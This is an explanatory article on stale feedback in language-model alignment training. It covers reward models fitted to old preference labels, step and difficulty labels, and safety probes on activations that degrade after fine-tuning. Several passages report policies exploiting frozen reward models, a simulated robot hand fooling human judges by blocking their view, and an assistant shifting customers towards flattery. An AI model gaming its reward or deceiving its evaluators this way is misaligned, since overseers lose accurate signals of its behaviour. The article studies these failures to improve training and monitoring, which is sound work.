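# Stale feedback in AI alignment: training on judgments computed before the model changed

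## How stored feedback is used to train language models

Stale feedback is a stored judgment about a model's behaviour that developers reuse after it has become wrong or uninformative, because either the model or the standard for judging it has changed. It mainly affects alignment training, in which developers train a language model that already writes fluent text to behave as they and its users want. This training needs far more judgments than people can supply one at a time, so developers prepare them in advance, as human labels, a scoring model fitted to those labels, or a collection of example answers. They then keep using these judgments while training changes the model.

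Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer customers' messages. In March, staff compare pairs of the model's replies and mark the better one in each pair. Training begins in April, and the March marks remain its only evidence of what the shop wants. By May, the model writes replies quite unlike the ones staff compared. How much harm this mismatch does depends on how training uses the marks.

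### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method of training language models on stored feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits Paul Christiano and co-workers with popularising its standard form in 2017, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) still calls it the dominant approach to aligning large language models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In RLHF, the number comes indirectly from people.

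Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. They first draw several responses to each prompt from the policy and ask people to compare them. Comparison works better than grading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early trials struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks on an absolute scale.

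*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in a second set of 33,000. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 preference pairs (two outputs for one prompt, with the better one labeled), and a ranking of nine yields 36. The labels were noisy from the start, since two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time.

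These pairs are the first thing in the process that developers make once and keep. Each pair records a person's judgment of text from a particular checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. The shop's March pairs show which of two replies from the March model the staff preferred, so they include no judgments about kinds of replies that model never wrote.

Next, developers fit a reward model, usually another language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. The link between those numbers and the labels is a formula that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) traces to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952 and that researchers still use as standard. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

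P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a customer complains that a parcel is ten days late. Reply A apologises and explains how to claim a refund, while reply B quotes the delivery terms. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, a difference of 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or about a 73% chance that a member of staff prefers A. A difference of 2 would give 88%.

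The training procedure fits the reward model by comparing such probabilities with the stored labels. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, if the staff chose A, and −ln(0.27), about 1.31, if they chose B. The procedure adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

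The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would fit the label just as well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. The labels constrain scores only for the kinds of replies that were compared, so a score for any other kind is an extrapolation. Extrapolation is imperfect even among familiar replies. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to the choices of four-fifths of their labellers, the models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

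Human preferences may not fit a single scale: people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model must then compromise, and the compromise that fits best depends on which pairs are common in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses behind its training data, even with unlimited labels. The paper contrasts this with a model that takes both responses at once and predicts the preference directly, which in the ideal case does not depend on that distribution. With finite data, both kinds of model depend on it to some extent.

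In the last step, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. InstructGPT's developers used another 31,000 prompts here, without human labels. They also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. This movement is usually measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, one of which was to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model is valid. The method's designers therefore knew early on that this range is limited, but the penalty only restricts how far the policy moves and doesn't extend the range.

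The current model writes the responses, but they are scored using older human judgments. Responses from the current model are called on-policy, and those from an earlier or different model are called off-policy. The shop's assistant, for example, writes its replies in May, and a reward model fitted to the choices staff made in March scores them.

### Why developers store judgments at all

The most obvious reason to train on stored feedback is that reinforcement learning needs too many trials for a person to practically give feedback on each. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists this first among the economic advantages of a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on 2 million responses and used at most 60,000 human labels. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) later put the price of one human comparison of two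 summaries at about $0.67. At that rate, 60,000 labels would cost about $40,000, and labeling all 2 million responses would cost about $1.3 million.

Collecting labels throughout training can also slow it down. Ziegler and colleagues tried this and had to pause the run whenever the labellers fell behind schedule. Their system kept at least 1,000 unanswered comparisons in the queue so that the labellers would not run out.

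The continuous system was also hard to debug. It joined labelling, reward modelling and policy training into one process, so a bug in any part broke the whole, and the researchers often had to switch back to stored data to debug it. Quality control was harder too, because by the time the checks identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. A frozen reward model makes debugging much easier, because a developer can inspect it in isolation, rerun the policy training with one setting changed, and know that the scoring was the same both times.

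In the same experiments, the effect of stored labels on quality depended on the task. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, policies trained on labels for the starting model's text did about as well as policies that received new labels throughout training. For summaries, human judges preferred the output of the continuously labelled policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Results varied widely between training runs and the researchers could not run many repeats with human labellers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Ziegler and colleagues nonetheless chose a compromise for future work: label a batch, freeze the reward model, train the policy, then label a new batch from the new policy. Ouyang and colleagues described the same loop, but most of their comparisons came from policies trained on demonstrations, and only some from policies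 trained with reinforcement learning.

Developers still have a reason to store feedback even when machine labels are cheap. Lee and colleagues used a language model instead of people to compare responses, at an estimated $0.06 per comparison in 2023 prices. They noted that developers can afford a very large labeller because it does its labelling once, before reinforcement learning starts. On summaries, their largest labeller matched human preferences 78% of the time and their smallest 63%. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between old judgments from a strong labeller and fresh judgments from a weaker one.

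### Three forms of stored feedback

The first form of stored feedback is the fitted reward model. It is the most flexible form because it can score any text, including kinds of text its labels never covered.

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. This training is offline, meaning it uses a dataset fixed in advance, so both the responses and the labels are old. Online training instead samples and scores new responses as it goes. If the shop trained its assistant directly on its preference pairs, the May model would still be trained on March replies, some of which it might no longer write.

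*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) describes a language model that drafts replies to customers' online reviews. Its developers built preference pairs from historical reviews and responses because collecting feedback from live users would have cost too much. They also worried that conventional offline methods keep the policy too close to mediocre data, so they loosened the constraint. This gives the policy room to improve on the old replies, but the further it moves from them, the less evidence the data provides about the quality of its output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names two main challenges with preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on the output of the model being trained. The second makes the first worse because every change in the model requires another round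 of collection.

The third form starts from a constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave. Developers have a language model apply it, either to write and revise example answers or to pick the better of two responses. Both uses come from Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. Human labellers don't need to see the individual examples. Once the answers exist, they are as fixed as any label, and they can also go out of date if someone rewrites the constitution. Suppose the shop's rules allow refunds within 30 days and a language model writes 5,000 example replies from them. If the limit changes to 14 days, those replies will still be based on the old rule.

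### The word "stale", and a dilemma

Lee and colleagues introduced the term "stale" for a judge. They applied it to the reward model in the standard arrangement, which developers fit to responses from the initial policy. As training proceeds, the policy's responses resemble those first ones less and less, so the scores become less reliable even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also call old responses stale. To save time, an algorithm may draw one batch of responses and update the policy on it several times, so the later updates use text written by an earlier version of the policy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy fell for every algorithm tried when the number of updates per batch was raised from 4 to 16. Yet between 80% and 95% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time)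 still passed the paper's test for being on-policy. A response can be stale without its feedback being stale, since the correct answer to a sum stays correct whichever version of the policy wrote it. A new customer reply can also get a badly outdated score.

Casper and colleagues explain why retraining the reward model is not enough to solve the problem of stale feedback. A reward model fitted only to old data is likely to misgeneralise, giving wrong scores to unfamiliar responses, and policy training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar responses that score highly. Leike and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models, and that nobody can correct the loopholes they find without further feedback. But if developers retrain the reward model on the policy's current responses, the content of its training data depends on the policy. Features that the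 reward model overrates become more common in that data, features that it underrates disappear, and the error becomes hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing alternatives.

In the shop, this might begin with a reward model that slightly overrates apologies. Training makes the assistant apologise more, until it apologises in every reply. The staff then label a new batch of pairs in which both replies apologise. The formula uses only the differences between the two replies, so these labels show which reply is better in other respects but not whether the apology was worth having. The reward model therefore continues to overrate apologies, even though the new labels are accurate.

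Later work gives qualified support to the second half of the dilemma. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites experiments in which a reward model trained alongside one policy could fail when used to train a new one from scratch, which suggests that such a reward model fits its own policy's behaviour more than the task. Gauthier and colleagues analysed the retraining loop mathematically and found that the standard procedure omits a term for the effect of the policy's current output on the reward model's future parameters. Without that term, they argue, the policy can settle into producing low-quality responses that score highly, and retraining on those responses reinforces the mistake. In their experiments on small neural networks, this was especially likely when the reward model was too limited to represent what people wanted. This is more a reason to retrain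 carefully than to keep the old reward model, since the 2023 survey also reports that repeatedly improving the reward model worked better than fitting it once to old data.

Casper and colleagues class the dilemma as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address it. In their account, much depends on when developers collect new labels. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the policy drift toward responses for which the scores mean little. It is hard to know which is happening, because without labels on the policy's current responses, a rising score looks much the same whether or not the responses are improving.

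## Which stored judgments go out of date

Before training on stored feedback, a developer can recompute a sample of the judgments by the same method. The feedback is stale if the new judgments differ from the old ones or would teach the model more. In May, for example, the shop could ask its staff to compare 200 of the March pairs again, along with 200 pairs of replies that the May model has just written.

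It matters what "the same method" includes. A frozen reward model gives a March reply the same score in May as it did in March, so running it again tests nothing. The developer has to return to wherever the evidence came from. For a reward model that means people, for anything measured by sampling from the model it means the current model, and for answers written from rules it means the current rules. The procedure has three steps:

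1. Write down what each stored judgment describes: a particular text, a whole range of texts, one checkpoint, or somebody's rules or tastes.
2. Recompute a sample of the judgments on the original items. Compare the rate of change with how often the method disagrees with itself on a single day.
3. Have the current model produce new items, and judge those by the same method. Check whether the stored feedback covers such items and whether it is right about them.

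### Labels on fixed responses, and judges fitted to them

A preference label on two fixed replies usually comes out the same when people judge the pair again, because neither text has changed. But the label can lose relevance when the model changes. If the May assistant never quotes the delivery terms, a label that penalises quoting them discourages something the assistant has already stopped doing. A new pair would compare two replies that the assistant might actually write. The old label is still worth keeping, because it becomes relevant if the assistant starts quoting the terms again.

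A reward model trained on those labels can become wrong as well as irrelevant, because it also scores replies that nobody compared. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) shows this on an artificial task, in which a model had to produce a particular run of numbers within a longer output. The researchers trained a verifier on the original model's outputs, then trained a policy against that verifier. The verifier was inaccurate on the new policy's outputs. They could tell because the task has a known right answer, which most alignment training lacks. The shop would find such errors only by asking staff about May replies, since the reward model may still be accurate on March ones.

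### Labels that describe a checkpoint

Some stored judgments are measurements of one model at one time, even though they look like facts about a text. They can become false as the model learns, even if no text, rule or opinion has changed.

Labels for single steps of a mathematical solution are one kind of judgment that can go out of date. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so a method called Math-Shepherd (Wang and co-workers, 2024) has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and checks the final answers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn the results into a label. The soft label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt does and 0 otherwise. Both depend on how well that particular model continues from the step. A correct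 step gets a low label if the model makes mistakes later, and a wrong step gets a high one if the model corrects the error.

Suppose an early checkpoint recovers from a certain wrong step 5% of the time. With eight attempts, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If a later checkpoint recovers 30% of the time, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. Recomputing the label will then nearly always mark the step as good, even though it is still wrong.

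Xie and colleagues used seven models to label steps that people had already checked. Agreement with the human labels, measured by F1 (a score that combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect), ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. The three general-purpose models, including one with 32 billion parameters, did worse than a specialised mathematics model with 1.5 billion. F1 rose for all seven models when a language model discarded the attempts that had succeeded only by correcting the step being labelled. The experiment shows that the labels depend on the model, but it doesn't show how quickly they change during training, because it compared different models rather than successive checkpoints of one.

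Developers usually fit a reward model to such labels. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trained one on about 200,000 solution attempts, using the estimated success rates directly as targets. Like any fitted model, a reward model of this kind can misjudge unfamiliar solutions, and on familiar ones it may keep predicting an old model's chance of success.

One remedy is to store a step's correctness separately from its success rate. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step a correctness label, supplied by the language model DeepSeek-V3, and another label for the share of attempts that succeed. Only the success rate needs measuring again when the model changes.

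Old attempts may also keep some value if developers use them differently. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the advantages of any policy, including an outdated one, can serve as step rewards and still lead to the best policy for the original task. A step's advantage is how much better a policy does after taking that step than after its usual choice. Raw success rates have no such guarantee and can lead to a worse policy. The proof covers where training ends up under ideal conditions, but not how fast it gets there. Some developers already use a second policy on purpose. Process advantage verifiers, as *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes them, combine the current policy's success rate with the progress that a separate reference policy makes from one step to the next.

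Training examples that admit ignorance have the same weakness. *R-Tuning* (2023) first finds the questions that the original model can't answer, then trains it to decline those and answer the rest. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this method, partly because many others had adopted it, and puts "I don't know" in place of the answer. That reply is accurate for the model that was tested, but if the model later learns the answer, the stored reply trains it to deny what it knows.

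Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured how often this might happen. They trained Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well and then retested it on the others. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they scored the model by the probability it gave to the right letter. That score had started below 0.5 on 5,175 questions, and it rose on as many as 69% of them. On TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, the score was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the correct one. It had started below 0.5 on 42,457 questions and rose on only 12% to 23% of them. Part of the gap may come from the measures, because a probability can rise slightly while a share of ten answers moves in steps of a tenth. On both sets a score could rise without reaching 0.5, so these figures are upper limits on how many "I don't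 know" answers became false.

Zhu and colleagues then avoided using "I don't know" as the training answer for questions on which the model was improving. This raised their combined score for truthfulness and helpfulness in six of eight comparisons. It did not make the model refuse less, although they had set out to fix excessive refusal. On MMLU, Llama 3 refused about 37% of questions with this filter and 27% without it, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. So there is decent evidence that choosing these labels more carefully helps, but much weaker evidence that outdated labels cause such models to refuse too often.

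### Difficulty ratings

When answers can be checked automatically, as in mathematics, developers often choose training problems by pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common practice of keeping only the problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. For *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), developers measured pass rates with five attempts per problem, using the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning. They also filtered some of the data by another model's pass rates.

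The reason for preferring middling problems lies in group-relative training, which compares several responses to the same problem. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula for the advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

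The reward r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group gives no learning signal. For a group of eight responses and a pass rate p, this happens with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8.

If a problem's stored pass rate of 0.5 is still accurate, the probability that all eight responses pass or all fail is 2 × 0.5^8, or about 0.8%, so almost every group gives the model something to learn from. If the model has improved and its true pass rate is now 0.98, the probability rises to 0.98^8, or about 85% (the chance that all eight fail is negligible). The developer still generates eight responses each time, and most are wasted, while the stored rating marks the problem as ideal. The waste grows quickly as the true pass rate approaches 1, from 17% of groups at 0.8 to 43% at 0.9.

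Bae and colleagues compared old and new difficulty ratings when training a model with 3 billion parameters. When they filtered the problems once, using the initial model's pass rates, the trained model averaged 26.3 across five mathematics benchmarks, the same as with no filtering. When they measured pass rates again at each training step and applied the same limits, the average was 29.8. Filtering once with a stronger model's ratings gave 28.4. The problems were easier for the stronger model than for the initial model but harder than for the final trained model, so the stronger model's ratings may have been closer to how hard the problems were for the model during most of its training.

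Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, measured the error in estimates of how hard each problem is for the model. Even two fresh measurements of the same model's failure rate differed by about 0.17 on average, because each used only a few attempts. Every existing method they tried was off by more than 0.25, and the errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. More accurate estimates mostly made training faster and had little effect on the finished model. Choosing problems at random gave 67.4% accuracy on a standard mathematics test, and choosing them by estimated difficulty gave between 67.9% and 69.8%. Asking the model itself how hard each problem was produced inaccurate estimates, but it reached the same 69.8% as the correction that Zhou and colleagues devised.

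The longer a rating sits unused, the more likely it is to be out of date. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that on a large dataset the policy may improve substantially before training returns to the same problem. Methods that predict difficulty separately for each prompt can also lag behind the policy, according to *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026). The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the problems again with the current policy between major stages of training.

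*MiMo* (2025) found that removing every problem that had become easy made training unstable. The developers instead moved solved problems to a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%.

### Classifiers trained on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Developers can train probes to detect harmful requests or personal information, for example, and mostly use them to monitor models. A probe used as a judge in training would also go out of date, because developers fit it to one checkpoint's activations and training changes those activations.

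In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related tasks on two open models, froze the probes, and altered the models in twelve ways. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about one in seven fine-tuned cases, AUC fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe.

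How often probes degraded depended heavily on their task. Across all the updates, performance dropped sharply in 57% of cases for personal-information probes but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes, even though some of the fine-tuning had targeted refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will break if the behaviour it covers is retrained, or keep working if it isn't.

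The changed model's activations usually still contain the information, but the old probe no longer reads it correctly. New probes that Duan fitted to the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case only had to regain half the lost AUC or rise above 0.70 to count as repaired. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes decayed almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that a similar map restored their performance in all nine cases.

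Refitting may recover less after reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, using a probe to read which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss.

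Some probes stay accurate much longer than others. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a model's benchmark performance during its initial training. One design, fitted at step 400,000, still had an AUC of about 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. Because results vary this much, developers need to retest each probe after each round of training. Retesting takes fairly little work, because a harmful request in the old test set is still harmful and only its activations need recomputing.

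### Changed rules and changed tastes

Stored feedback can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed, as the example replies did when the shop changed its refund limit. A rule change has a date and a written text, so the shop can search for the affected preference pairs and relabel them, or rewrite the affected answers.

Changes in taste are harder to spot. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, and vary with context and the wording of the question. Lambert counts this as a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. The lecture notes give no measurements, so they don't settle how much drift a developer should expect over a few months. Non-stationary DPO, a variant of DPO, allows for drift by giving older preference pairs less weight. That makes sense if tastes are moving steadily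 in one direction, but it discounts good evidence if they haven't moved.

The model may itself be changing what people want, a possibility that Micah Carroll and co-workers examined in 2024. If months of flattering replies have taught the shop's customers to expect flattery, their new labels will differ from the old ones, and the old labels will count as stale under the recomputation test. The shop still has to decide whether the old taste or the new one should count, because the test can't settle that. Training on the new labels would reward the assistant for having changed its customers' tastes.

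### Telling staleness from other faults

Noisy labels also change when someone recomputes them. If the shop's staff agree with one another only as often as InstructGPT's contractors did, about 73% of the time, then about 27% of the March labels could come out differently in May even if none had gone stale. A fair test compares March-to-May agreement with the agreement between two people on the same day. With 400 pairs, a rate near 73% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so sampling error could explain a fall to 71% but not one to 60%.

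Some errors in a stored pass rate remain however many attempts are averaged. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that problems a strong model consistently failed, in tests of 16 attempts each, were often ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. The pass rate on such a problem may stay low however much the model improves, and the answer key is what needs correcting.

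Collecting new judgments doesn't help if the method of judging was wrong from the start. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people judged from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it, because the judges couldn't see the difference. The developer needed a better view, since new labels from the same images would have repeated the error. Step labels based on estimated success rates can have both faults. The rate was never a reliable measure of whether a step is correct, and it also goes out of date as a measure of success when the model changes.

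Overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the judge's score while true quality falls, can happen even with a judge fitted the same day. If an up-to-date judge scores 16 replies of equal quality, and its random errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will exceed that reply's true value by about 1.8 on average, because the top reply is the one with the luckiest error. Training that favours high scores selects for such errors, and quality falls if they reward something harmful. Refitting the judge corrects its existing errors on current responses, but the next round of training will start selecting for new ones.

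## Measuring how far a model has moved from its feedback

The age of stored feedback doesn't show how much the model has changed since. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a paper on training with responses that arrive late, distinguishes policy lag from policy drift. Lag is the number of training updates since an older copy of the model wrote a response. Drift is the distance between the probabilities that the older copy and the current model give to each next token. A few large updates may change a model more than many small ones, so a developer has to measure drift directly.

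Suppose the shop's staff sort the assistant's replies into three types. Plain replies answer the question, padded replies add detail the customer didn't ask for, and fabricated replies contain invented facts, such as a delivery date the courier never gave. The judge is a reward model fitted to the March labels, and staff check how often it misjudges each type.

| Reply type | Probability in March | Probability in May | Importance weight | Judge's error rate |
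|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Padded | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 10% |
| Fabricated | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | 60% |

In March, the judge was wrong about 7% of replies (0.70 × 5% + 0.29 × 10% + 0.01 × 60%). The same calculation for May gives 23.5%. The judge's error rate on each type of reply has not changed, but its overall error rate has more than tripled because the assistant now often writes the type of reply the judge handles worst.

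### Four measures of drift

An importance weight is the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. For fabricated replies it is 0.30/0.01, or 30. As Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues explain in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), multiplying each old result by its weight before averaging gives an estimate for the current model. If the shop does this with the judge's March errors, it gets the May figure of 23.5% without judging any May replies. This assumes that the error rate for each type of reply hasn't changed, which can't be checked from the weights.

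KL divergence is the average logarithm of the weight, taken over the current model's responses:

KL(new, old) = sum over responses of new × ln(new / old)

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.30 × ln(0.43) + 0.40 × ln(1.38) + 0.30 × ln(30), or about 0.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A developer can estimate it by sampling responses from the current model and averaging the log-weights. Swapping the two models gives 0.47, so the order matters. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have moved but not whether the move was good. If the third type were unusually helpful replies instead of fabricated ones, the result would still be 0.89.

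Coverage is the degree to which stored data contains the responses that the current model produces. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient that averages the weights themselves:

C = sum over responses of new × (new / old)

C is 1 when the models are identical and grows as coverage worsens. In the example, it is 0.30 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 1.38 + 0.30 × 30, or about 9.7, nearly all of it from fabricated replies. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of distance between distributions (some papers halve it). Researchers also use "coverage" to mean the probability that a model gives to high-quality responses before alignment training, as in *The Coverage Principle* (2025). That probability determines whether later training or sampling can bring out those responses.

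The effective sample size converts drift into a number of labels. For n stored responses with weights w, it is

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If all the weights are equal, the result is n, and if one weight is much larger than the rest, the result is close to 1. For a large sample, it approaches n/C. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) calls this relationship well known. If the shop has 10,000 labelled March replies, they are as useful for estimating an average over May replies as about 10,000/9.7, or 1,030, labelled May replies.

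The loss is larger for preference pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) weights each pair by the product of its two responses' weights. A pair of fabricated replies has a weight of 900, and the shop should expect only one such pair among 10,000 from March. Squaring C gives about 94, so after reweighting, 10,000 March pairs are worth about 107 May pairs.

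An effective sample size does not measure whether the judge is right. If the judge had erred on 5% of every type of reply, the same drift would have left its error rate at 5%. A small sample can also make the effective sample size look far too high. Suppose the shop calculates it from only 100 March replies. There is a 37% chance that none of them is fabricated, and the formula would then typically return about 73 when the true value is about 10. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against judging reliability from the variance of the sampled results because the sample may lack the items that cause the trouble.

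The average weight is a partial check for responses missing from the sample. It should be 1 over the old model's responses, but it would be about 0.71 in the sample without fabricated replies. An average well below 1 suggests that the current model often produces something the sample lacks. An average near 1 is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because a response too rare to appear in the sample may have gained only a little probability overall.

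### Applying the measures to real text

Whole responses seldom repeat, so software calculates a response's weight from the probabilities of its tokens. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this weight as the product of the tokens' weights, which makes it very sensitive to small changes. If the current model assigns each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability the old model did, the response's weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

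Some software calculates the effective sample size over single tokens, as do Fakoor and colleagues, who point out that response length alone then doesn't lower the result. But the figure no longer describes whole responses, which are usually what people label. Suppose the squared weights average 1.01 at every token. The effective sample size is then 99% of the tokens. Over a response of 500 tokens, the averages multiply to 1.01^500, or about 145, so the effective sample size is 0.7% of the responses. One developer could therefore report 99% and another 0.7% for the same drift.

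Sorting replies into types, as the shop does, is a third way to measure drift. It can hide drift within a type, for example if fabricated replies move from wrong dates to wrong prices. Calculations on exact text, however, count every change of wording, including changes that don't affect the judgment. A developer who has the resources should use both methods.

The old probabilities also need to be accurate. *FlashREINFORCE* recommends storing them when the model writes each response, because the generation software and the training software can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Fakoor and colleagues report an extreme case, in which they generated responses at lower numerical precision than they used for training. Although no response was stale, a standard training method left the model worse than before training on all five benchmarks by the thirtieth iteration.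 A developer should therefore measure the effective sample size at the start of training, when there is no drift, and compare later values with that baseline.

Some evidence suggests that the effective sample size can give early warning. *Stable Asynchrony* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using responses up to ten updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence spiked and reward and test accuracy fell sharply. The paper reports similar collapses on other reasoning tasks. However, the rewards in the mathematics run came from checking final answers, so they could not go out of date. The experiment therefore shows that old responses can destabilise training, but not that a low effective sample size predicts errors in an old reward model.

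Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, describe a symptom that a developer can track without any old probabilities. They sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the reward model's scores. The variance of these differences fell as training went on, which they attribute to the reward model losing its ability to tell responses apart. Another possible explanation is that the policy had begun to write more similar responses. A developer could separate the two explanations by asking people to compare some of the pairs. If people still have clear preferences where the scores are nearly equal, the reward model is failing to detect differences that people can see.

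### Why more old labels may not help

A low effective sample size suggests an obvious remedy, which is to collect many more labels of the same kind. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this can fail even with unlimited labels. In their terms, a reward model fitted to the first policy's responses is an inconsistent estimate for later policies, meaning that it doesn't approach the right answer as the data grows. Their argument has five steps:

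1. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some true reward, and all the labelled pairs come from the first policy.
2. The reward model can't represent that true reward exactly, whatever values its parameters take.
3. With unlimited pairs, fitting therefore finds the best compromise for the first policy's responses.
4. Training changes the policy, and the best compromise for its new responses is generally a different one.
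5. More labels from the first policy only bring the reward model closer to the old compromise, and policy updates based on its scores are generally wrong too.

The shop's replies show how bad this can get. Suppose staff mildly prefer padded replies to plain ones because padding looks thorough, and strongly dislike fabricated ones, so that the true Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for plain, 1 for padded and −2 for fabricated. Suppose also that the reward model can't check facts and its only input is a reply's level of detail, which is 0 for plain, 1 for padded and 2 for fabricated. It can learn only how many points to award per level of detail.

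With unlimited March pairs, the best fit is about +0.73 points per level, because nearly all the informative pairs compare plain replies with padded ones. The March reward model therefore predicts that staff will prefer a fabricated reply to a plain one 81% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. More March pairs would make the +0.73 estimate more precise without correcting this error. With unlimited May pairs, the best fit is about −0.70.

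Ackermann and colleagues offer this as an explanation of overoptimisation and use it to justify reweighting old labels. The argument shows that an error can remain, but not how large it is or whether better scores mean better behaviour. The paper compares a policy trained on the old compromise with one trained on the new compromise and scores both using the new compromise, so the second policy wins by definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether people would prefer its responses, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the reward model does not necessarily lead to the best policy.

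### If the reward model can represent the preferences
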